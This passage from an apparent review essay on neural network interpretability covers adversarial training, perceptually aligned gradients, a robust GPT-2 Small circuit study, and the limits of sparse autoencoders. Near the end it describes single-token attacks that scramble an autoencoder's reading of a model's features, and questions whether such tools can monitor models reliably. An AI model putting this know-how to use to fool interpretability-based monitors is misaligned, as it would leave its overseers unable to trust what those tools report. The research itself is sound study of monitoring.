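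With an ordinary ResNet-50, the search succeeded while the first image looked almost the same as before, so two pictures of quite different things had nearly identical activations. With a robust ResNet-50, the first image turned into something that resembled the second. This worked from different starting images, and even when the second image belonged to none of the classes in the training data. (Feather and colleagues made their metamers with much the same search, and people still found the late-layer metamers of robust networks harder to recognise than natural images.)

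Engstrom's team then limited how much the pixels could change. They could match the robust network's activations closely only when the limit was much larger than the perturbations used in training. Training against tiny changes had therefore also affected how the network represented images with much larger changes. They saw this wider effect as the human prior that Ilyas and colleagues wanted to build into training.

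Their test of single neurons has more to do with readability. They changed an image to make one neuron in this layer fire as strongly as possible, without any of the usual measures for making the result look natural. In ordinary networks, this produced patterns that meant little to people. In robust networks, it produced the same recognisable feature for a given neuron, such as stripes or red limbs, from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the neuron most also contained that feature. *Feature Visualization* had found no particularly meaningful neurons in GoogLeNet's corresponding layer, even with those measures. But Engstrom's team judged the pictures by eye, and looked only at the extremes of each neuron's range.

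### Pictures from a classifier

If a robust network's score for "zebra" rises only when something visible changes, changing an image to raise that score should make a zebra appear. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated images this way in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They sampled a starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the chosen class, then used PGD to raise the class score. The same method filled in missing parts of photographs and turned rough sketches into realistic pictures.

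The robust classifier scored 259 on the Inception Score, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. This common measure is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. The robust classifier did worse on a measure that compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the two measures disagree because the robust classifier's images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so tend to make the scoring classifier confident too.

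The robust classifier used to generate these pictures labelled only 45% of ImageNet images correctly. Knowing that its "zebra" score responds to stripes would partly explain how it works, but not why it mislabels most photographs. Robust features can also be the wrong ones for the task. Santurkar and colleagues trained one robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, and it seems to have used the backgrounds. When they tried to use it to turn one animal into the other, the scenery changed instead.

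The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about robust models being aligned with people rested mostly on visualisations, and that nobody had yet done an in-depth study with human subjects.

### Why the gradients look natural

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposed a more exact mechanism in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). Most lists of pixel values look like static, and photographs occupy only a thin curved surface, or manifold, among all possible images. A small change to a photograph can be split into a part along the surface, which leaves it looking like a photograph, and a part off the surface, which doesn't.

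Suppose someone adds small random noise $u$ to image $x$, equally strong in every direction, and $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part that points off the surface. For small noise, the network's output $f$ changes by the gradient times the noise, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left(f(x+u)-f(x)\right)^2}\;\approx\;\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

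The left side is the share of the network's sensitivity that comes from off-surface noise, and the right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the surface had 100 dimensions, a gradient in a random direction would have about 97% of its squared length off the surface and would look like static. If off-surface noise doesn't affect a network's output, its gradient must lie along the surface, and following that gradient changes the image in a natural-looking way.

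Adversarial training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of direction, so it isn't obvious why it should favour one. Srinivas and colleagues consider a simpler method that penalises the length of the gradient. Shortening the part along the surface makes the classes harder to tell apart, because real images differ in those directions. Training can shorten the part pointing off the surface first, because doing so doesn't reduce accuracy.

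Their experiments fit this account. Ordinary ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 were more sensitive to off-surface noise than to noise along the surface. Stronger robust training reduced the off-surface sensitivity while the other stayed about the same. Past a certain strength both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. To score how natural a gradient looked, the researchers compared it with the change that an image generator would make to render the picture more typical. The similarity peaked at intermediate strength, so the most robust network did not have the most natural gradients. (AlexNet's activations, not people, supplied the similarity scores.)

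Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the best possible classifier would have no gradient on parts of an image that carry no information about the label. When they added an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of digits, both an ordinary and a robust network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust one. But if every part of an image is informative, even the best classifier's gradient covers the whole image and can't single out what matters.

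### A natural gradient and a tangled computation

A gradient with respect to the input depends only on how a network's output varies with its input, so it doesn't show whether the steps between them are readable. Someone could add a layer to a robust network that replaces the activations with random weighted sums of them, followed by a layer that undoes the mixing. The network's outputs and gradients would stay the same, but the neurons in the new layer would be meaningless mixtures. So although the natural-looking gradients of robust networks are good evidence of what the networks respond to, they are weak evidence that anyone could follow the computation.

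The same mathematics helps explain the dispute about SmoothGrad's averaged heat maps. Averaging gradients gives the gradient of the averaged function, which here is a smoothed version of the network. SmoothGrad's clean heat maps are faithful to that smoothed network, but the ordinary network they are supposed to explain may behave differently.

Zimmermann and colleagues included an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their large study of whether people can predict which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly. When people were given synthetic images as examples, they did substantially better on the robust network than on the ordinary one, and better than on any other network except GoogLeNet. With photographs as examples, the networks mostly didn't differ significantly. If the robust network's units were much easier to understand, people should have done better with photographs too,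 so adversarial training seems to have improved the synthetic images more than it made the units easier to understand.

Robust networks also draw the boundaries between categories in different places than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two robust classifiers labelled differently, such as one that the first labelled a lion and the second a race car. They made 1,008 pictures using pairs drawn from four strong classifiers, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

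Each of the four agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it and another classifier disagree. The average across the four had to be 50%, because whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two classifiers agreed. The narrow range does show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. The results for 17 other robust models, which had no part in making the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

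### A matched test on GPT-2 Small

Elimadi's August paper on toy networks left open whether less superposition makes a real network easier to interpret. The next month, Elimadi (2026) tested this directly in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained versions of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters.

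All the versions started from the same published model and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. One continued with ordinary training, while six also trained against attacks. Nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, so the attack changed the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, by at most 5% to 10% of their average length. Each attack took ten PGD steps. The training loss was a weighted sum of the loss on normal text and the loss under attack, with a weight of 0.2 or 0.5 on the loss under attack.

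A comparison of circuits is only fair if the models do the same task equally well. Elimadi's task was to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to" with the right name. The robust models chose correctly on 99.4% or 99.5% of prompts and the ordinary one on 99.6%. Elimadi also checked whether a ten-step attack did little more damage than a single-step one, since a model can seem robust only because the attack is weak. Four of the six models passed. The main comparison used the most robust of these. Attacks raised its loss by 0.362, compared with 1.642 for the ordinary model.

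A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the ordinary model's, using the same number of dictionary entries and the same number active per token. On the name task, 1,196 entries were active at the relevant words for the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 for the ordinary one. Elimadi needed 276 entries for the robust model and 343 for the ordinary one to account for 90% of the estimated effect on the answer.

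Elimadi then looked for circuits among the model's original components, 144 attention heads (units that move information between words) and 12 larger blocks of neurons, with 32,491 connections, or edges, between them. A gradient-based method ranked the edges by their estimated importance. Elimadi kept the top ones and gave all the others the values they would have had if the two names in the prompt had been swapped. Faithfulness is then the share of the original score that the kept edges recover. These are the smallest circuits that reached each level, out of the sizes tested:

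| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 512 edges | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 edges | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A rough account of the ordinary model takes fewer edges, but a nearly complete one takes far more. Elimadi calls anything below 85% a partial subgraph rather than a circuit. All four robust models that passed the check needed 1,000 to 2,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%. The result was similar for a second pair trained on different text, where the ordinary model needed 8,000 edges at 95% and the robust one needed 2,000.

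The eightfold difference at 95% is less solid than it looks, as the underlying scores show:

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 73% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| Robust model | 61% | 91% | 97% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

The robust model reached 97% with 2,000 edges but only 92% with 4,000. If a circuit had to reach 95% and stay there as edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the ordinary one 16,000, only a twofold difference. The fourfold difference at 90% is also sensitive to small changes in score. The ordinary model's score hardly changes between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a shift of one or two points would greatly change how many edges it needs to reach 90%.

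The ranking method might favour the robust model too. It estimates each edge's importance from gradients, and adversarial training tends to make a network's output change more smoothly, which could make those estimates more accurate. The robust model's circuit might then be smaller because the search worked better, rather than because the computation is simpler. Elimadi acknowledges that the circuits are the smallest this method found, not the smallest that exist.

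The study has one author and covers one small model, one main task and one kind of adversarial training. Elimadi measured the circuits on 200 prompts without estimating how much the results would vary with other prompts, and did not repeat the ordinary training run. Every version started from the same ordinary network. Elimadi had tried training from scratch, but after 9.9 billion tokens the ordinary model scored only 55.4% on the name task. The results therefore apply to a network made robust after ordinary training, which may have kept much of its original circuitry.

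### The price of robustness

Adversarial training made GPT-2 Small worse at a second task, completing a range of years with an end year later than the start year. The score, which is the total probability given to later years minus that given to the rest, fell from 0.671 in the ordinary model to 0.442 in the robust one, even though performance on the name task hardly changed.

Strong robust image classifiers still lose a good deal of accuracy under attack. The four that Reznik and colleagues used to make their pictures label 71.0% to 79.7% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 42.2% to 62.3% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust models label 50% to 84% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 93.58% for its ordinary reference model. Differences in model size and training data may explain some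 of that gap.

Robust networks now sacrifice less accuracy on CIFAR-10. A recent model in *VanillaBench* correctly classifies 95.51% of unaltered images and 87.28% under a perturbation of total size 0.5. The robust network of Ilyas and colleagues scored 90.83% and 70.90%.

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because the network has to be attacked throughout. Reznik and colleagues' four classifiers were trained against three-step PGD, which adds three passes through the network to each ordinary one, so each update takes roughly four times the work. A ten-step attack takes correspondingly more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how the computation needed changes with size for language models trained to detect spam. The number of examples needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% fell with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{-0.42}$. A model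 ten times as large would need about 38% as many examples, but if each example takes ten times the computation, the total still rises almost fourfold. Pretraining compute rises faster than this, so larger models reached the target with a smaller share of their pretraining compute. No model trained against random tokens, a weaker attack that takes less computation, reached the target.

It is unclear whether any leading model is trained against small perturbations in this way. The language models in these experiments are tiny by the standards of 2026. When companies call their training "adversarial", they may mean training on harmful or misleading prompts, which may not affect a network's features in the same way.

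### Helpful or necessary

Adversarial training plausibly makes networks easier to read, but the evidence is patchy. Gorton and Lewis found that it reduced superposition in toy networks, while Bereska and colleagues found that it sometimes gave networks more features. Adversarial training also makes synthetic pictures of units easier to use, and it made GPT-2 Small's nearly complete circuits smaller. But Elimadi counted entries and edges without describing them, and a circuit of 2,000 edges isn't readable just because it is smaller than one of 16,000. Nobody has yet described randomly chosen features in matched ordinary and robust networks and checked which descriptions hold up on new inputs.

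None of this shows that a network needs robust training to be readable. The curve detectors come from an ordinary network, and the circuit that Cammarata and colleagues built by hand from their description of those detectors behaved much like the original. Ordinary training therefore left at least one family of neurons that can be explained faithfully and readably, though making a whole network readable might still require robust training.

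The ordinary GPT-2 Small also shows where that claim might still hold. About 3% of its edges recovered 87% of its score on the name task, but reaching 98% took another 15,000 edges. A sceptic would expect something like this if the rest of the score came from many small contributions, like the 400 weak coordinates in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task. The extra edges might instead be redundant copies of a simple mechanism, or the ranking might have put a few important edges far down the list. To find out, someone would have to work out what the extra edges do in the ordinary model. Explaining the robust version wouldn't answer that question or help anyone who has to check an ordinary network already in use.

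## How much of a network sparse autoencoders make readable

Sparse autoencoders are a fair way to test the existence and importance claims because researchers can apply them to an ordinary network without changing its weights. The largest tests used language models, where the closest equivalent to a simple edge or texture feature is a feature that responds to one particular token.

### What the first dictionaries contained

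Bricken and colleagues worked with a small transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 dictionary entries on eight billion of its activations, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 entries most closely. One entry responded to Arabic script, another to DNA sequences, and another to base64, a way of writing computer data in ordinary letters and digits. No neuron did the same job as any of these entries. For example, the neuron whose activity best matched the DNA entry's responded mostly to other things.

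Hand-picked examples can't settle the existence claim, so one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of each one's activation. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. Weak activations fitted the descriptions less well than strong ones, perhaps because some entries point in slightly the wrong direction.

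The team also tested how features affect the model's output. Anthropic's language model Claude read a description of a feature or neuron and predicted whether that feature or neuron made a particular next token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the researchers held a feature at a high value while the small model generated text, the text matched the feature's description.

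A feature can seem arbitrary and still have a short description. The dictionary had three features for base64. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. It responded to base64 that encodes ordinary English characters, a pattern that can't be seen in the string itself but can be checked by decoding it.

Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including this one, fitted the feature's description. Strong activations fitted the descriptions, but weaker activations of the bridge feature included responses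 to other bridges and monuments. The researchers had picked these four features for their simple meanings, so the ratings don't apply to all the features. They also reported that features for abstract subjects influence the model's behaviour in ways related to those subjects.

In the largest dictionary, 65% of the entries were useless because they never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reduced that share to 7% in a 16-million-entry dictionary for GPT-4 by changing how they initialized and trained the SAE.

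### Replacing a layer with its reconstruction

Running a network on only its readable features would test the importance claim directly, and an SAE allows something close to this. Researchers replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which leaves out whatever the SAE failed to capture, and then run the remaining layers. A language model's loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next, so the rise in loss measures how much the missing part mattered for prediction. The size of the reconstruction error can't measure this, because a small part of the activations might matter much more than a large part.

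The usual way to report the result compares the rise with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero:

$$\text{share of loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss using 4,096 dictionary entries, and 94.5% using 131,072 entries and a weaker sparsity penalty. They advised readers to treat these figures with considerable caution. They expected a long tail of features, with each further part of the loss taking more entries to explain than the last.

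Gao and colleagues found a worse problem with this measure in large models. They replaced the activations in GPT-4's residual stream, the running total that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Setting that to zero wrecks the model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss after zeroing is 12.0 and the loss with the SAE is 2.18. The share recovered is $9.82/10$, or 98.2%, but a rise of 0.18 is large for a language model, where years of work may go into gains of that size. (The three losses are invented, but 98.2% is what Gao and colleagues got for GPT-4.)

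"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" measures the quality of a reconstruction by how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced GPT-4's original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. So the autoencoder's 16 million entries preserve most of what makes GPT-4 a competent language model, but lose roughly what it gained from the last tenfold increase in compute. Much of what sets a strong model apart from a weaker one may therefore be in the part the autoencoder misses.

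This is the best available measure of what readable features leave out, but it can overstate how much is readable because it counts every dictionary entry at its exact activation, including entries that nobody can describe. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every input perfectly with one entry each and reveal no structure. The measure can also understate how much is readable, because the missing part may contain readable features that a better SAE would find. The average loss doesn't show whether the model gives the same answers, though Gao and colleagues also tracked the change in the model's predicted probabilities.

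Bricken and colleagues described a stricter test that would replace each feature's activation with the one a reader predicts from its written description. The rise in loss would then measure how much the descriptions leave out. The researchers estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices, and a proper test needs many passages.

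The coverage figures for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 may not carry over to newer models. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and that the error falls more slowly with dictionary size than it does for smaller models. Researchers have since traced circuits in later Claude models with related methods, but tracing a circuit for one prompt doesn't measure how much of the model a dictionary covers.

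### The part the dictionary misses

If the missing part consisted only of readable features that the SAE hadn't learned yet, bigger dictionaries would eventually find them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on open models from Google and Meta with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the SAE's error from the original activations $\mathbf{x}$, and split the error into two parts:

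$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \;=\; \underbrace{B\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} \;+\; \text{nonlinear error}.$$

When a feature is missing from the dictionary, the error includes its direction each time the feature is active, and a matrix can capture that part of the error. Features that the SAE has yet to learn should therefore produce linear error. Engels and colleagues found that linear error made up about half of the error overall, and between 15% and 72% depending on the SAE.

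Larger dictionaries reduced the linear error. But in the middle layers, with the number of active entries held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the original activations as the dictionary grew. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. If the trend continues, some error will remain however large the dictionary gets. Gao and colleagues had seen a similar floor when they fitted a curve to their own reconstruction errors.

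The nonlinear error also seems to differ in kind from the linear error. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each, the one trained on the nonlinear error had worse reconstruction and less interpretable entries. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to their size.

This may be the best evidence for the importance claim in language models, but there are two explanations that don't require unreadable features. The first is that the SAE creates some of the error by activating the wrong entries. That would raise the loss even if the original activations were fully readable, because the substitution would add false information as well as remove real information. Choosing the entries more carefully for each input reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly, though predicting it from the SAEs of earlier layers reduced it more. The second is that some features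 don't lie along a single direction. Engels had earlier found features arranged in circles in two language models. An SAE has to approximate a circle with many separate straight lines, even though a person might describe it easily.

Training SAEs on a narrower subject also reduces the part of the network's activity that they fail to capture, but doesn't eliminate it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B with ones specialised in clinical text. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, but a larger share of that error was nonlinear. They could learn many medical features that the general SAEs had missed, but neither kind could capture some of the activity.

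### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

The randomised-weights test from Adebayo and colleagues (2018) also works on SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran it on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on several versions with random weights. As a control, they also used a trained model but replaced its input vectors with fresh noise at every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time.

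Researchers drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in new passages were the ones that activated the feature. If SAE features reflect what a network has learned, the random networks should have scored near chance. Only the control did, and in many settings the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models.

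However, the SAEs found different kinds of features in trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low, and most entries responded to only one or a few tokens. A random network still passes on some information about which word it received, so an SAE can find an entry for the word "file" even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues say the SAE might even be describing such a network correctly.

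Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing when they shuffled their small model's weights. Many of the features they got responded to a single token, and others responded to odd subsets of code or mathematical typesetting that they couldn't sensibly describe. A person reading the entries could see a difference that the automatic score in the larger models mostly didn't reflect.

A high average score is therefore poor evidence against the existence claim, since the claim allows for trivial features such as single-token ones. The evidence against it has to come from features that go beyond single tokens, such as those for DNA and encoded English, and the blind ratings suggest that these were not rare. The random-network test doesn't affect the loss measure, because a random network predicts text so badly that substituting a reconstruction can't reveal anything.

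### Dictionaries that hardly learn

Heap and colleagues randomised the network, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. In the first version, they fixed every entry's direction at its random starting value and trained only the encoder, which decides when entries become active. In the second, they fixed the encoder's weights and trained the directions. In the third, they trained everything but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random start at 0.8 or above.

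To test readability, researchers had one language model describe 200 randomly chosen entries and a second use the descriptions to predict which of 100 new passages activated each entry. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.50. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The SAE whose directions had to stay near their random starting values scored 0.88, and some of its entries seemed to represent abstract things such as future events and deadlines.

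The constrained SAE did nearly as well as the fully trained one on other measures. It explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%. In an editing test, the researchers tried to change one fact about a subject without disturbing others, such as changing the country of Paris to Japan while keeping its language as French. The constrained SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

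However, calling these directions "near random" understates how much they can learn in training. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Gemma 2 2B's layer has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. Training could therefore raise an entry's similarity to a real feature from about 0.02 to 0.6 while keeping its similarity to its starting point at 0.8.

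The versions with completely fixed parts are a cleaner test, and they did worse. They explained 58% and 60% of the variation and scored at most 0.63 on editing. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of entries reached a readability score of 0.7. But fixed random directions matched trained ones on one task, which was to find a single entry that detects a known concept such as a text's language or sentiment. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will detect the concept by luck.

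These SAEs also worked on the activations of a trained network. If Gemma arranges its activations by meaning, even an arbitrary direction may respond to related texts, much as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 with random directions in image classifiers. The results show that a readable entry may not be one of the units the network computes with, but they don't show that the network lacks readable features.

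Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Some features were much rarer than others, as in real text. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. It seems possible, then, to reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features.

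Recovering features may be harder in the artificial data than in a real network. When features have random, overlapping directions, the interference in reading one of them is about $\sqrt{k/n}$ times the strength of a feature, where $k$ features are active in $n$ dimensions. This is $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45, in the artificial data, and would be $\sqrt{160/2304}$, or 0.26, for Gemma with 160 active features. But the artificial features were independent of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations in real networks to make recovery harder.

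They call their results a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. They propose that anyone with a new design should show that it clearly beats the random versions.

### Different dictionaries, and simpler methods that do better

If an SAE found the network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. But Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the random starting weights as one of the problems with SAEs. The papers they cite for this include *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025).

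That is hard to reconcile with one true list of features, but some features do recur in separately trained models. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two separately trained copies of their small transformer. The DNA and Hebrew features each had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.92, and the base64 feature had one with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers chose these features for study and they are distinctive, so they may be more stable than most.

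Bricken's team also suggested that dictionaries differ because the network has tight clusters of similar features, which a dictionary with limited room covers with fewer, broader entries. Their dictionary of 512 entries had one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 had three, and larger ones had many more. Two dictionaries could then divide the same clusters differently and both be usable summaries, though a sceptic can reply that a faithful explanation shouldn't depend on a random number chosen before training. The team's explanation also fits an old mathematical result, mentioned by Korznikov and colleagues, that the data don't determine a sparse dictionary uniquely without strong assumptions.

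The other disappointment of 2025 was that SAEs underperformed on practical applications. Korznikov and colleagues cite two groups that found this, one of them a Google DeepMind team led by Lewis Smith. A common alternative is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train with labelled examples to detect one concept from a layer's activations.

When probes outperform SAEs, that counts against SAEs as a tool but gives the sceptics little support. If a probe can detect a concept that the SAE failed to isolate, such as "this request is harmful", the network still represents something people can name, so part of what the SAE's dictionary leaves out is readable. However, a probe can't find a feature that nobody thought to look for.

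### Vision models and human labels

Researchers can check SAEs more directly on vision models, because people have already labelled large sets of photographs with what they show. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs of birds with labels for details such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes with labels for objects. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two ordinary vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each label, they looked for up to three dictionary entries that together became active on the images with that label.

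A match might come from something that merely accompanies the labelled detail, so they also made pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image editor gave a bird with a plain breast a spotted one, for example, or removed the umbrella from a street scene. If the matched entries track the detail, they should switch on when it appears and off when it disappears. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

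where each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether any matched entry is active. Suppose the entries for "spotted" go from active in 10% of the originals to 60% of the edited images, and those for "plain" go from 70% to 30%. The score is $0.5-(-0.4)=0.9$, out of a possible 2.

Trained SAEs clearly beat untrained ones on both measures, and untrained ones scored close to zero on the edited pairs. This answers part of the criticism from the random baselines, since chance doesn't explain how trained SAEs pick up human concepts. Klotz and colleagues didn't test SAEs whose directions stay near a random start, which would be a harder comparison. On the bird photographs, two common automatic measures barely differed between trained and untrained SAEs, and a third was higher for the untrained SAE.

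Linear probes matched the labels much better than any of the SAEs did, so the vision models contain information about beaks and breasts that the dictionaries don't represent as separate entries. Larger dictionaries didn't reliably help. One design matched the bird labels better as its dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, but its response to the edited images peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more entries that fit a label by chance, and it may also split one concept among many narrow entries. The method counts only concepts that somebody labelled, so it would miss a readable feature like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

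Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, scored vision SAEs by how well a description of an entry predicts its activations. The hypothesis in the title is that a network's activations are sums of many nearly perpendicular directions, each corresponding to a concept people can understand. The researchers cut each image into 16 squares and had one model caption each square. They then gave a language model the captions and an entry's activations, and had it describe what the entry responds to and use that description to predict the entry's activations for other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

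They tried three SAE designs on three vision models and three sets of photographs. The readability scores in this table are averages over the nine combinations:

| SAE design | Entries active at once | Variation explained | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

All three reconstruct the activations very well, but none is very readable by this measure. The first two are hardly sparse, and people hoped SAEs would explain activations with far less than half the dictionary active at once. The third, which is sparse, has the best average.

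The captions are another weakness. They omit visual detail, and many of the resulting descriptions used generic words. In a survey, 16 people described two entries and predicted their activity, and their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 over 14 images. With so few images, the true correlation could be between about 0.13 and 0.87. Kim, Kim and colleagues had described thousands of vision transformer features by hand, so the captions may partly explain the low scores.

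Chiaburu and colleagues also found that measures of SAE quality mostly don't agree with one another. As they understand the hypothesis, sparse activity and nearly perpendicular directions should go together, but the sparser dictionaries had directions that were more alike. This might mean that the hypothesis is wrong about the networks, or that the SAEs used several entries for the same thing.

### Changing the explanation with one word

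Adversarial examples were first a reason to distrust networks, but the same kind of attack can also target explanations of them. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed a single token in a short text and examined the effect on the SAE's reading. (This is a different team from Li, Wang and colleagues, who questioned whether non-robust features are real.) The altered text looks different to a reader, unlike a perturbed photograph, but most of it is the same.

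They compared the $k$ most active entries before and after the change. If $I$ and $I'$ are the two sets, the overlap is

$$\frac{|I\cap I'|}{k}.$$

In Gemma 2 9B, the most damaging single-token changes cut the overlap with the original reading to roughly 20–30%. Other changes nearly doubled the overlap with the reading for an unrelated text. The researchers could also switch particular entries on or off, succeeding with more than 60% of the entries they selected in most settings and with about 90% when switching them off. They failed only to switch on the least active entries, many of which were probably dead.

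The network itself seemed much less affected. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful or a review positive. After the attack, the rate at which the probes missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in several cases it did not rise. When the researchers asked the models what the altered texts were about, the answers seldom mentioned the inserted token.

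However, the probes can't show that the activations barely moved. An SAE computes its list of features from the activations alone, so if the list changed, the activations did too. A probe for "harmful" measures one direction and would miss changes along thousands of others. Some of the new features on the list may have accurately reflected the odd new token. A better comparison would measure how far the whole activation vector moved and whether the model's predictions changed as much as the SAE's list did.

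Ordinary edits test how stable the entries are when nobody is trying to disrupt them. When a language model swapped one word for a synonym, the overlap in active entries fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and the SAE. None of the entries the researchers were tracking switched on or off. So a strongly active entry seems fairly safe from accidental changes, but the full list of active entries is less stable than the meaning of the text.

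Interference may be one reason for the fragility, since an SAE's encoder reads overlapping directions just as a later layer of the network does. Nobody has checked whether this happens in Li and colleagues' attacks. If it does, an SAE could list a network's readable features correctly on ordinary text and still give a false reading when someone is trying to deceive its user.

Li and colleagues conclude that SAEs may be unsuitable for monitoring models without a way to clean up their readings, but they don't reject SAEs altogether. They suggest using the attacks to find unreliable dictionary entries and filter them out. This would help someone who monitors a few well-tested entries. It would help less with explaining the whole network, because each entry removed leaves more of the network unexplained.

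## Unfamiliar methods and hidden signals in language models

The sceptics assumed without argument that people can't describe a pattern they can't perceive or a method they would never have thought of. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors were a small counterexample. Language models provide harder tests. Researchers have found that some add numbers by a strange method, and that others pick up a preference from lists of numbers that seem unrelated to it.

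### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised these, but needed around 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right. By then it had learned a general but unusual method for solving the problem.

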